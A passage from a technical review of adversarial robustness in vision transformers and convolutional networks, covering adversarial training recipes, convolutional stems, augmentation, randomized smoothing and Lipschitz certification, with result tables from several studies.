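The table shows accuracy in percent, with AutoAttack run on 5,000 images. All training attacks were ℓ∞, so the ℓ2 (radius 2) and ℓ1 (radius 75) columns measure robustness to types of attack not used in training.

| Network | Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
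| ViT-S | Random initialization, 50 epochs | 61.5 | 31.8 | 35.5 | 15.1 |
| ViT-S | + standard pre-training | 66.8 | 39.1 | 34.5 | 12.6 |
| ViT-S | + strong augmentation | 65.2 | 39.2 | 37.3 | 16.2 |
| ViT-S | + 300 epochs | 69.2 | 44.0 | 37.5 | 15.1 |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | Random initialization, 50 epochs | 62.8 | 34.4 | 39.2 | 20.4 |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | + standard pre-training | 71.2 | 44.3 | 47.1 | 23.2 |
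| ViT-S, convolutional stem | + strong augmentation | 69.9 | 44.0 | 47.1 | 25.9 |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | + 300 epochs | 72.5 | 48.1 | 50.4 | 26.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T | All steps | 72.4 | 48.6 | 38.0 | 14.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | All steps | 72.7 | 49.5 | 48.4 | 24.5 |

Pre-training, augmentation and longer training raised ViT-S from 31.8% to 44.0%, and the convolutional stem raised it further to 48.1%. ConvNeXt-T scored only 1.4 points higher, a difference that may not be meaningful with one training run per network. Both families used LN from the start, so replacing the normalization layer did not contribute to these gains.

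Singh and colleagues also trained a network that kept the ViT's layout but replaced attention with convolutions. It reached 44.2% with a patch stem and 45.9% with a convolutional stem. ViT-S scored almost the same with the patch stem and about 2 points higher with the convolutional stem. Attention therefore mattered less than the training procedure.

### Initialization

Standard pre-training helped ViT-S more than any other single step, adding 7.3 points with the patch stem and 9.9 with the convolutional stem, compared with 4.5 for ConvNeXt-T. The pre-trained network has almost no robustness, but Singh and colleagues argue that its low clean loss makes the first stage of adversarial training much easier.

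This choice was not obvious, because *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) had attributed the weak adversarial training results of Shao and colleagues to a non-robust starting point. Those ViTs may only have needed a better training recipe from the same starting point.

Starting from weights pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21k changed robust accuracy by no more than 0.4 points in either direction, so ordinary ImageNet weights are enough.

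The main failure to watch for in the first epochs is collapse, where the network learns nothing. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a collapsed network is right about 0.1% of the time, and its loss stays near ln 1000 ≈ 6.9. One of the ConvNeXt-T runs by Debenedetti and colleagues collapsed, with a clean accuracy of 0.08%. If the loss is still near 6.9 after the learning rate has warmed up, more epochs are unlikely to help.

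### The stem

The ordinary patch stem maps each 16×16 patch to a token in one linear step. The convolutional stem uses four 3×3 convolutions that each halve the width and height. They reduce the width of a 224×224 image to 112, 56, 28 and finally 14 positions, which gives the same 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. The convolutional stem increases the computation of ViT-S by 8% and its number of weights by 3%.

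The convolutional stem helped most against attacks not seen in training. With the full recipe, it raised ViT-S's accuracy by 4 points under ℓ∞, 13 under ℓ2 and 12 under ℓ1. With the patch stem, the other steps together left ViT-S's ℓ1 accuracy unchanged at 15.1%. For ConvNeXt-T, the convolutional stem raised accuracy by less than a point under ℓ∞ and about 10 points under each of the other norms.

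The ℓ1 benefit did not extend to larger ViTs. After 50 epochs, the convolutional stem had raised ViT-B's robust accuracy from 50.0% to 52.6% under ℓ∞ but lowered it from 33.1% to 31.2% under ℓ1. ViT-M, with 39 million weights, also lost about one percentage point under ℓ1.

The layout of the stem matters as well. Singh and colleagues tried several on ViT-S, here with accuracy in percent after 50 epochs:

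| Stem | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | 39.2 | 37.4 | 16.5 |
| Four convolutions, each halving the width | 43.3 | 46.3 | 27.0 |
| Two convolutions that each divide the width by 4, then two that keep it | 39.3 | 45.8 | 33.2 |

Shrinking the image earlier improved ℓ1 robustness but reduced ℓ∞ robustness. Liu and colleagues saw the same trade-off on CIFAR-10 when they made patches larger. A developer who expects attacks on a few pixels, which ℓ1 describes better than ℓ∞, might therefore prefer the last stem in the table.

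Nobody has explained why the stem helps so much against unseen attacks. Every convolution in these stems has its own LN and GELU, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the convolutions from that of the extra normalization.

Because no public weights existed for the modified networks, Singh and colleagues initialized the stem at random, kept the pre-trained weights everywhere else, and ran 50 to 100 epochs of standard training. Clean accuracy returned to within about one percentage point of the original. A larger gap after this training suggests that the stem needs more of it before adversarial training begins.

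### The training attack

More attack steps make training more robust and more expensive. With E epochs and K attack steps, the network processes each image about

$$E\,(K+1)$$

times, since each epoch needs K passes for the attack and one for the weight update. For ConvNeXt-T with the convolutional stem, one step and 50 epochs cost 100 passes and gave 46.4% robust accuracy. Two steps cost 150 passes and gave 47.5%. In the 300-epoch runs, going from two steps to three raised accuracy from 49.5% to 50.2% but added 300 passes. Two steps are a reasonable default. These counts leave out the standard pre-training.

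Training with Auto-PGD gave slightly better robustness than training with ordinary PGD. After two-step training, ConvNeXt-T reached 46.5% robust accuracy with Auto-PGD and 45.4% with PGD, although PGD gave higher clean accuracy (72.8% versus 71.0%).

Training against an attack that is too weak can produce a network that only looks robust. Debenedetti and colleagues saw this with XCiT, a transformer whose attention compares channels instead of tokens. After training with a one-step attack, their largest XCiT was more accurate than the medium one under ten-step PGD (52.2% versus 51.5%) but less accurate under Auto-PGD (46.1% versus 47.6%). Retraining the large network with a two-step attack raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 43.8% to 47.6%. Developers should run a stronger attack on a few hundred validation images during training, because a growing gap between accuracy under the weaker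 and stronger attacks is an early warning.

Debenedetti and colleagues also measured how close a k-step attack comes to a 200-step one:

$$d_k = \frac{L(x+\delta_k) - L(x+\delta_{200})}{L(x+\delta_{200})}$$

If the loss is 2.7 after one step and 3.0 after 200, then $d_1$ = −0.1, meaning the one-step loss is 10% below the 200-step loss. Throughout training, one-step attacks came closer to the 200-step loss on a small XCiT trained with weak augmentation than on a ResNet-50. They fell much further short on the same XCiT design trained with strong augmentation. The XCiT trained with weak augmentation may have become more robust because it trained on stronger attacks, but the evidence is only a correlation across a few networks.

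### Strong or weak augmentation

Debenedetti and colleagues recommend almost no augmentation, which seems to contradict Singh and colleagues. They started with the usual recipe for standard transformer training and changed one part at a time. These are the results for XCiT-S12, with 26 million weights, under AutoAttack at 4/255:

| Recipe | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Usual transformer recipe | 71.7 | 28.7 |
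| + attack radius rises over the first 10 epochs | 72.0 | 29.4 |
| + only cropping, flipping and colour changes | 71.7 | 38.8 |
| + weight decay of 0.5 instead of 0.05 | 72.3 | 41.8 |

Weaker augmentation alone added 9.4 points. The recipe also raised DeiT-S from 32.7% to 37.9%. Bai and colleagues, who kept strong augmentation but phased it in gradually, reached 35.5%.

The disagreement most likely comes from the different starting weights. Debenedetti and colleagues trained from random weights, so their network had to learn to recognize objects while facing attacks and heavily distorted images. Singh and colleagues started from a network that already classified such images well. Training failed for them too when they tried strong augmentation on a ConvNeXt with random weights.

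The architecture and the weight decay also matter. Singh and colleagues varied both for their two networks with convolutional stems, starting from pre-trained weights and training for 50 epochs. The table shows ℓ∞ accuracy in percent.

| Augmentation | Weight decay | ViT-S | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping only | 0.05 | 44.3 | 42.2 |
| Cropping, flipping, colour changes | 0.05 | 43.6 | 45.3 |
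| Strong | 0.05 | 44.0 | 47.5 |
| Strong | 0.005 | 44.0 | 47.2 |
| Strong | 0.5 | 37.2 | 27.5 |

The two studies hardly conflict on the ViT. Once it had pre-trained weights, the augmentation changed its robust accuracy by less than a percentage point, and only ConvNeXt clearly benefited. Strong augmentation might matter more for a ViT trained for 300 epochs, but Singh and colleagues didn't run that schedule without it.

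Weight decay shows why mixing the two recipes is risky. A value of 0.5 improved XCiT by 3 points with weak augmentation but worsened ConvNeXt-T by 20 points with strong augmentation. Debenedetti and colleagues suspect that a large weight decay helps by replacing the regularization lost with the augmentation. If so, combining it with strong augmentation may regularize the model too much. The higher value also made PoolFormer, a transformer-like network without attention, collapse even with weak augmentation.

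A developer with pre-trained weights can use strong augmentation and a weight decay of 0.05. Training from random weights is likely to work better with weak augmentation, a weight decay of 0.5 and an attack radius that increases gradually. If clean and robust accuracy both fall when augmentation is increased, the network is probably underfitting and needs either milder augmentation or more epochs.

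### Schedule and checkpoint selection

Training for 300 epochs instead of 50 added 4 to 5 points for ViT-S and 2 for ConvNeXt-T, but took six times as much compute. A developer with limited compute should add the pre-trained weights and the convolutional stem first, because together they brought ViT-S to 44.3% in 50 epochs.

Long adversarial training can cause robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising while accuracy on attacked test images falls. Singh and colleagues guarded against it by choosing the checkpoint that scored best on 4,000 images outside the test set. A one-step attack was enough to choose among checkpoints of small networks, but several checkpoints of larger networks scored almost the same under it, so they used a ten-step attack for those.

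A trained network can also be trained further at a larger radius. After 25 more epochs at 8/255, ViT-S with the convolutional stem had 28.2% robust accuracy at that radius, compared with 25.0% for an XCiT-S that Debenedetti and colleagues had trained from scratch at 8/255.

Enlarging the test images from 224 to 288 pixels raised the same ViT-S's robust accuracy at 4/255 from 48.1% to 49.3% without further training. Since resolution alone can add a point, comparisons between normalization layers should hold it constant.

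### Final evaluation and leading models

The last check is for misleading gradients, which Square Attack can expose. Debenedetti and colleagues found no sign of them in XCiT-S12. Of 5,000 images, the model still classified 2,345 correctly under both versions of Auto-PGD. FAB then caused one more error, and Square Attack caused none.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compare 21 robust networks on the same 1,000 ImageNet images at 4/255. They took most of the networks from the RobustBench leaderboard as of February 2025, so newer models may have overtaken these. They left out three entries built on top of other networks in the study. The table gives a selection of the scores, with accuracy in percent. MIMIR is a training method from 2024.

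| Network | Weights (millions) | Normalization | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 197 | LN | 79.7 | 62.3 |
| Swin-L, trained with MIMIR | 197 | LN | 79.0 | 61.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L, convolutional stem | 198 | LN | 78.1 | 60.5 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 | LN | 78.8 | 60.1 |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 87 | LN | 76.8 | 56.0 |
| ViT-B | 87 | LN | 74.7 | 49.7 |
| Modified WideResNet-101-2 | 104 | BN | 74.6 | 49.6 |
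| ResNet-101 | 45 | BN | 71.0 | 42.2 |

Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the order of the first four is uncertain. All four use LN, two with attention and two without, which shows that LN is compatible with the highest robust accuracies in the study.

These results don't establish that LN is better than batch normalization (BN), because the networks with BN are smaller and older designs, and ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule than the LN networks from the same source. Training also makes a large difference within a single architecture. Three versions of Swin-B, all with LN and 88 million weights, scored 38.8%, 53.1% and 57.7%.

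A classifier with a high robustness score can still label images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues generated images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed and asked people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers used to make the images matched people's choices about half the time, no better than guessing, while the majority choice of other people matched them about 86% of the time. Other work, including a 2025 study of robust CLIP models by Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, has found that adversarial training brings networks closer to biological vision in some respects. But it constrains a network only near its training images, and the images Reznik and colleagues generated could lie far from those.

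### Depth, activation and normalization in a ResNet

The BN networks in the table can improve a good deal without a new type of normalization. *RobArch* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained more than 150 networks on ImageNet, mostly ResNet-50 variants. To save time, it used 15 epochs of one-step adversarial training and tested with ten-step PGD at 4/255. *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to other datasets and training methods. The two papers report the same AutoAttack scores on ImageNet, so they aren't independent confirmation.

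ResNet-50 started at about 30.5%. The table shows how much each change added or removed on its own.

| Change to ResNet-50 | Effect on robust accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| SiLU activation instead of ReLU | +3.6 |
| Deeper and narrower | +2.9 |
| GELU instead of ReLU | +2.7 |
| Later downsampling in place of max pooling in the stem | +2.5 to +2.7 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation, which reweights channels for each image | +2.1 to +2.2 |
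| Patch stem, 4×4 | +1.1 |
| No BN after the first convolution of each block | +1.2 |
| No BN after the last convolution of each block | −0.8 |
| One activation per block instead of three | −5.6 |
| Instance normalization (IN) instead of BN | −21.9 |

The size of the IN effect is misleading because the network with IN barely converged. The result shows that IN didn't work with this recipe, but it doesn't show that a well-trained network with IN would be fragile. The main experiments did not include LN.

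Removing one batch normalization layer per block added only 0.4 points when Peng and colleagues combined it with the other improvements, and the final design in *Robust Principles* does not include this change. Activation, depth and width mattered more.

To describe the balance of depth and width, they divide the number of channels W in each stage by its number of blocks D and average over all n stages except the last:

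$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{W_i}{D_i}$$

An ordinary ResNet-50 has 64, 128 and 256 channels and 3, 4 and 6 blocks in its first three stages, so its ratio of channels to blocks averages 32. The most robust networks had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. The modified network has 36, 72 and 140 channels and 5, 8 and 13 blocks, for a ratio of 9. Training was unstable for extremely deep and narrow networks, so a lower ratio isn't always better.

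The new depth and width, a better stem, squeeze-and-excitation and SiLU together raised accuracy under PGD from 30.6% to 39.7%. This gain is far larger than the variation between repeated training runs, which was about 0.3 points or less. The models kept BN throughout, including in longer adversarial training, where the same changes raised AutoAttack accuracy from 35.0% to 44.1%.

ViT developers should treat these effects as hints. The fast training method left Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T with almost no robustness, and Peng and colleagues think this is because such networks need different optimizers and learning rates. But the results on activations and stems agree with other work. Bai and colleagues also gained robustness by replacing ReLU with GELU, and Singh and colleagues did so by replacing patches with convolutions in the stem.

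### When theory predicts that adversarial training will generalize

A network that fits its attacked training images almost perfectly may still fail on new ones. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* proves that a simplified ViT can avoid this problem under certain conditions.

In the theory, each image has M patches. One patch contains a signal μ, a fixed vector that depends on the class, and the others contain random Gaussian noise perpendicular to both classes' signals. The attacker may move each patch by an ℓ2 distance of up to τ. The model has one attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer. The model must also have far more dimensions than training images and a small initialization.

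The result depends on the signal-to-noise ratio. For patches with d entries and noise of standard deviation σ, this is

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sigma\sqrt{d}}$$

If the number of training images times SNR² is large enough and τ is small compared with the signal, the training loss under attack approaches zero and the error on new attacked images is at most

$$\exp\left(-C\, d\, \mathrm{SNR}^2 \left(1-\frac{\tau}{\lVert\mu\rVert}\right)^2\right)$$

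where C is a constant. Suppose this bound is $e^{-10}$, or about 0.005%, without an attack. If τ is half the length of the signal, the exponent shrinks to a quarter and the bound rises to $e^{-2.5}$, or about 8%.

When the perturbation exceeds roughly ‖μ‖ divided by the logarithm of the attention layer's width, the attack cancels the difference between signal and noise that attention would otherwise learn. The patches then keep roughly equal attention weights, and the ViT behaves like a linear model. It can still become robust, but it needs a stronger signal or more data, and about M times as many training steps.

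The paper proves that no classifier can have a robust error below 25% once τ reaches ‖μ‖. The actual limit is stricter, because the two classes' signals are perpendicular and equally long, so the point halfway between them is only 0.71‖μ‖ from each. An attacker with that radius can give both classes the same signal patch, and any classifier must then be wrong at least half the time. The guarantee can therefore hold only at radii below 0.71‖μ‖.

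The theory doesn't show whether LN helps or harms, because the model it analyzes has no normalization, residual paths or MLP. Adding LN would also change the SNR, which the result depends on. The SNR compares the length of the signal patch with the typical length of a noise patch, and LN gives all tokens about the same length.

### What changes inside a fine-tuned ViT

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of a ViT-B/16 before and after training on images damaged by Gaussian blur or random noise. Despite the title, the damage was not chosen to maximize the model's error, so the results concern robustness to corruption and may not hold for adversarial training with PGD.

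Separate copies of the network were fine-tuned on 10,000 blurred or noisy images. The copy trained on the strongest blur improved from 64.9% to 75.3% accuracy on new blurred images. Training on one kind of damage made almost no difference to accuracy on the other kind or on undamaged images.

Gao and colleagues applied the final classifier to the class token after each block to see when the network reached its answer. The correct class became the top prediction in an earlier block in the fine-tuned copies than in the original, especially for blurred images.

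They then trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a layer's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared the features of each clean image with those of its damaged copy. Fine-tuning barely changed the similarity, which suggests that the ViT learned to use its existing features better without making them much more stable. They tested only the next-to-last block, so features in earlier blocks could have changed more.

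## Certified robustness and Lipschitz bounds

A robustness certificate proves that no change to a particular image within a stated radius can alter the model's prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have such a certificate. It is a lower bound on the model's true robust accuracy, while accuracy under the best known attack is an upper bound.

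A low certified accuracy can mean that the model is fragile or that the proof is weak. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026), a tutorial on certified networks, points out that a network can be hard to fool even if nobody can prove it. Exact verification is too slow for large networks, so researchers mostly use faster methods. Randomized smoothing adds noise to the image and works with any classifier. Lipschitz bounds limit how much each layer can magnify a change, so the choice of normalization layer affects them directly.

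### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns a classifier f into a new classifier g. To label an image, g makes many noisy copies of it, runs f on each and returns the most common answer:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\left[f(x+\delta) = c\right], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

A small change to the image barely shifts this cloud of noisy copies, so the vote can change only a little. If f gives the top class with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than R can change the winner:

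$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.32. For a radius of 0.5, the top class would need about 97.7% of the votes if the runner-up gets the rest.

The exact probabilities are unknown, so g estimates them by sampling. The guarantee holds only with high probability, and each image needs many passes through the network. The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. On a 224×224 image, σ = 0.25 means noise of about 64 grey levels per colour value, while an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5, spread evenly across the image, changes each value by only a third of a level.

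### Smoothed vision transformers and ResNets

Ordinary classifiers do badly on such noisy images, so Shao and colleagues put a denoiser, a small convolutional network, in front of each pretrained checkpoint. They trained a separate denoiser for each checkpoint, aiming to make the checkpoint give the denoised image the same label as the clean one. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent.

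| Checkpoint | Normalization | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, sharpness-aware minimization | LN | 63.2 | 50.4 | 35.6 |
| DeiT-S/16 | LN | 63.5 | 44.8 | 26.0 |
| ViT-S/16 | LN | 59.4 | 39.7 | 20.4 |
| ConvNeXt-S | LN | 51.6 | 34.8 | 18.8 |
| T2T-ViT-14 | LN | 40.4 | 30.4 | 18.2 |
| ResNet-50 | BN | 45.8 | 26.8 | 12.7 |

At a radius of 0.5, every network with layer normalization (LN) did better than the ResNet with batch normalization (BN). At 0.1, however, the ResNet did better than T2T-ViT-14, an LN transformer that builds its tokens by repeatedly merging neighbouring ones.

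Much of the ViT's lead may come from the denoisers. Shao and colleagues found it harder to train one for the ResNet. On noisy images, the denoiser raised ViT-S's accuracy from 5.0% to 64.8%, but raised the ResNets' from 6.0% to only 47.8%. The ViT was 17 points ahead before any certification, more than its 13-point lead at a radius of 0.5. At that radius, ViT-S kept 61% of its accuracy on denoised images and ResNet-50 kept 56%, a much smaller difference.

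The ConvNeXt result supports the claim that borrowing from transformers makes a convolutional network more robust. However, its published accuracies are all multiples of 0.4%, which suggests that they were measured on only 250 images and have a standard error of about 3 points.

These certificates also describe the smoothed classifier, not the original network. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.001 has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.39 on a 224×224 image, so a certificate at radius 0.4 covers it. The noise and the denoiser made ConvNeXt-S more robust. The smoothed classifier had certificates at radius 0.4 for 39.2% of images, while the original network kept only 15.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.001.

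At a radius of 0.9, certified accuracy was zero for every model, probably because too few noisy copies were sampled. With σ = 0.25, that radius requires $p_A$ to be at least 99.98%, and proving this with 99.9% confidence would take more than 43,000 noisy copies even if all of them got the same label.

### From a margin to a radius

A Lipschitz certificate needs only one pass through the network. Suppose the network's scores have a Lipschitz constant L under ℓ2. A perturbation δ then moves the vector of scores by at most L‖δ‖. In the worst case, this lowers the top score and raises its closest rival by the same amount, which reduces the margin m(x) by √2 L‖δ‖. The prediction therefore can't change within

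$$R = \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

A margin of 2 gives a certified radius of 0.35 if L = 4 and 1.41 if L = 1. Without a known L, even a large margin does not guarantee any radius. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

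Smoothing can be seen as a special case of Lipschitz certification. For any network, the noise ensures that Φ⁻¹ of each class's vote share has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Smoothing can therefore certify a ViT without analyzing its attention or normalization layers.

For an unsmoothed network, the usual bound on L comes from its layers. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a systematic review, give the two basic rules:

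$$\mathrm{Lip}(g \circ f) \le \mathrm{Lip}(g)\,\mathrm{Lip}(f), \qquad \mathrm{Lip}(f+g) \le \mathrm{Lip}(f) + \mathrm{Lip}(g)$$

Lipschitz bounds multiply when one layer follows another and add when the layers' outputs are summed. A linear layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix. A skip connection has a constant of 1, so x + f(x) has a constant of at most 1 + Lip(f). A ViT-Base has 24 such steps, one for each attention layer and each MLP. Even if every f had a constant of 1, the bound for all 24 would be 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

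A network's true Lipschitz constant can be far smaller than the product of its layers' constants. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two features by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product rule gives 100. But the two layers together leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

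Certified convolutional networks use layers with Lipschitz constants of at most 1, such as layers with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths. The product of these constants then stays at or below 1 at any depth, so training can concentrate on enlarging the margins. Transformers are harder to build this way because of layer normalization and attention.

### The Lipschitz constant of layer normalization

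LN's gain is largest for tokens whose entries barely differ, and only the small constant c keeps it from exceeding γ/√c. This explains why two papers appear to disagree. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SpecFormer*, describe LN as Lipschitz continuous, which is true if c is positive. Brau and colleagues write that LN's gain diverges as the token's variance vanishes, which happens only if c is zero.

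LN adds a small number c to the variance before dividing by its square root. With γ = 1, reducing c from 0.00001 to 0.000001 raises LN's Lipschitz constant from about 316 to 1,000, but it hardly changes the output for a token whose standard deviation is near 1. A ViT-Base has 25 LN layers, so this reduction could raise the product bound for the whole network about 3 trillion-fold while its predictions stay almost the same.

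BN is easier to certify than LN because its Lipschitz constant at test time is the largest value of |γ|/σ over the channels, which can be read from the trained network. However, this doesn't make a network with BN more robust.

### Dot-product attention

Ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) proved this in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*. The argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. The output for token i is then a weighted average of all N tokens, with the weight on token j proportional to $e^{a x_i x_j}$ for some constant a.

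If token i is at zero, all its scores are zero and its output is the plain average. If it moves slightly to the positive side, it starts to favour tokens on one side over those on the other, and the output moves towards them. The rate of change is

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i} = a\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{1}{N}$$

where Var(x) is the variance of the tokens. With a = 1 and the tokens 0, s and −s, the rate is 1 for s = 1, about 67 for s = 10 and about 6,700 for s = 100. No finite constant covers every s.

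In a ViT, LN prevents this. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, note that attention receives only normalized tokens, so their length can't exceed some R that depends only on LN's learned scale and shift. For n tokens of this kind, one attention head satisfies

$$\mathrm{Lip} \le \sqrt{3}\,\lVert V\rVert_2 \sqrt{\lVert A\rVert_2^2\, R^4\,(4n+1) + n}$$

V is the matrix that produces the tokens' contents, and A combines the matrices that produce the attention scores. In a ViT-Base with γ = 1 and β = 0, R is 27.7 and n is 197. If the largest singular value of each weight matrix is 1, the bound for one head is about 4,700. Halving γ would reduce the bound to about a quarter of that, because it is roughly proportional to R².

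LN therefore lowers the Lipschitz bound for the whole network by limiting attention's constant, but raises it because LN's own constant is large. A ViT with BN would need some other limit on token length.

The bound grows like $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. Castin and colleagues built inputs that reach this rate, using one token set apart from a cluster of identical ones. On real text, the local constant, which measures sensitivity near one particular input, grew more slowly in BERT, roughly like $n^{1/4}$. In pretrained GPT-2, its growth could exceed $\sqrt{n}$, apparently because the norm of the token vectors after layer normalization depended on the length of the text.

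If images behave like text, halving a ViT's patch width from 16 to 8 pixels, which gives about four times as many tokens, would double the worst-case bound and raise the typical local constant by about 40%. Because an ordinary ViT always receives the same number of tokens, Castin and colleagues consider it promising to divide the attention output by the bound, which would keep attention's Lipschitz constant at or below 1. However, a loose bound would shrink the output far more than necessary.

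### Attention and normalization layers with a known constant

Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with a distance. In their ℓ2 attention, the weights are

$$P_{ij} \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i W^Q - x_j W^K\rVert_2^2}{\sqrt{D/H}}\right)$$

where D is the token length and H is the number of heads. Distant tokens now get almost no weight, so they can't pull the output far. In the example with tokens 0, s and −s, the middle token nearly ignores the others when s is large. The method requires $W^Q$ and $W^K$ to be the same matrix, which limits what attention can learn. For one head of the ViT-Base above, their bound is about 24 instead of 4,700.

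Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LipsFormer*, went further and replaced every part of the transformer that they considered unstable:

- CenterNorm takes the place of LN. It subtracts the token's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its gain is about 1 apart from the learned scale, even for tokens whose entries barely differ.
- Scaled cosine similarity attention divides the vectors that it compares by their lengths, so a longer token can't get a higher score.
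- Weighted residual connections compute x + αf(x). If f has a constant of 1 and α = 0.1, 24 such steps have a bound of 1.1²⁴, or about 10, instead of 17 million.

The *LipsFormer* block also contains convolutions, and its training randomly skips some residual branches. LipsFormer's purpose is stable training rather than certification. Because it changes so many parts at once, comparing it with an ordinary ViT doesn't isolate the effect of replacing LN.

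### Certified accuracy of transformers

In *CertViT*, Gupta and Verma (2023) tried to certify pretrained ViTs. They replaced dot-product attention with ℓ2 attention and then processed each layer separately, alternating between two steps. One step moves every weight slightly towards zero, which tends to lower the layer's Lipschitz constant. The other adjusts the weights to keep the layer's outputs close to the originals. Fine-tuning then recovers some of the lost accuracy.

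They applied the same method to small convolutional networks. The table shows accuracy in percent, with certificates under ℓ2.

| Dataset | Radius | Convolutional, clean | Convolutional, certified | ViT, clean | ViT, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.58 | 98.2 | 61.3 | 97.8 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 81.2 | 69.1 | 75.1 | 33.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.14 | 42.4 | 25.4 | 46.2 | 9.1 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.14 | 38.1 | 26.3 | 36.3 | 2.3 |

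The gap in certified accuracy between the ViT and the convolutional network was small on handwritten digits and large on photographs. On CIFAR-100, the ViT had higher clean accuracy but about a third of the convolutional network's certified accuracy.

Even the ViT results may be too high. Gupta and Verma describe how they calculate the bound and give constants for linear layers, attention and GELU, but none for LN. If their networks kept ordinary LN and the calculation ignored it, the Lipschitz bounds are too low and the certificates don't prove robustness.

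They also estimated singular values by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. If the estimate were 1.9 instead of the true value of 2 in each of 24 successive layers, the certified radius would be 3.4 times too large. Brau and colleagues warn about this problem and about rounding errors. They describe a flawed certifier that declared a model robust on 98.42% of MNIST images, even though attacks found far more adversarial examples within the certified radius than that figure allows.

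As of 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with Lipschitz certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional models, and they considered Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilizing training than to certification. They also cite LipNeXt, which scales to a billion parameters and imitates convolutions by shifting feature maps.

### Lipschitz methods under attack

A lower Lipschitz bound doesn't necessarily make a transformer more robust in practice. Hu and colleagues kept ordinary attention and added a penalty to the training loss:

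$$\lambda\left[\sigma_{\max}^2(W^Q) + \sigma_{\max}^2(W^K) + \sigma_{\max}^2(W^V)\right]$$

$\sigma_{\max}$ is a matrix's largest singular value, and the penalty covers every head and layer. The comparison with ℓ2 attention and LipsFormer uses the same ViT-B design and adversarial training on ImageNet for all methods. The last column is accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy, and all figures are in percent.

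| Version | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ViT | 60.8 | 32.4 | 53 |
| Singular-value penalty | 62.3 | 32.6 | 52 |
| ℓ2 attention | 51.2 | 27.0 | 53 |
| LipsFormer | 45.0 | 20.8 | 46 |

The penalty raised clean accuracy by 1.5 points but hardly changed robust accuracy. The two designs with built-in Lipschitz limits did worse than the ordinary ViT. Lower clean accuracy accounts for the loss with ℓ2 attention, but LipsFormer also kept a smaller share of its correct predictions. Hu and colleagues suggest that strict Lipschitz limits make such networks less able to fit the data.

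Hu and colleagues' results on smaller datasets need more caution. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, ViT-S with the penalty scored 31.9% under 20-step PGD but 47.1% under AutoAttack, even though AutoAttack should be the stronger attack. They report no certified accuracy, so the study tests Lipschitz control only as a practical defence.

### Why a loose bound says little about vulnerability

Gupta and Verma's ImageNet results show how misleading a Lipschitz bound can be. The table gives accuracy in percent at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the image, changes each colour value by less than a tenth of a grey level.

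| Network after CertViT | Bound on L | Clean | PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T/16 | 10.9 | 57.9 | 32.4 | 21.7 |
| DeiT-T | 13.6 | 67.2 | 31.6 | 17.3 |
| ViT-S/16 | 72.9 | 69.2 | 51.3 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1,720 | 73.2 | 59.3 | 0 |
| ViT-L/16 | 1.7 billion | 77.8 | 74.8 | 0 |

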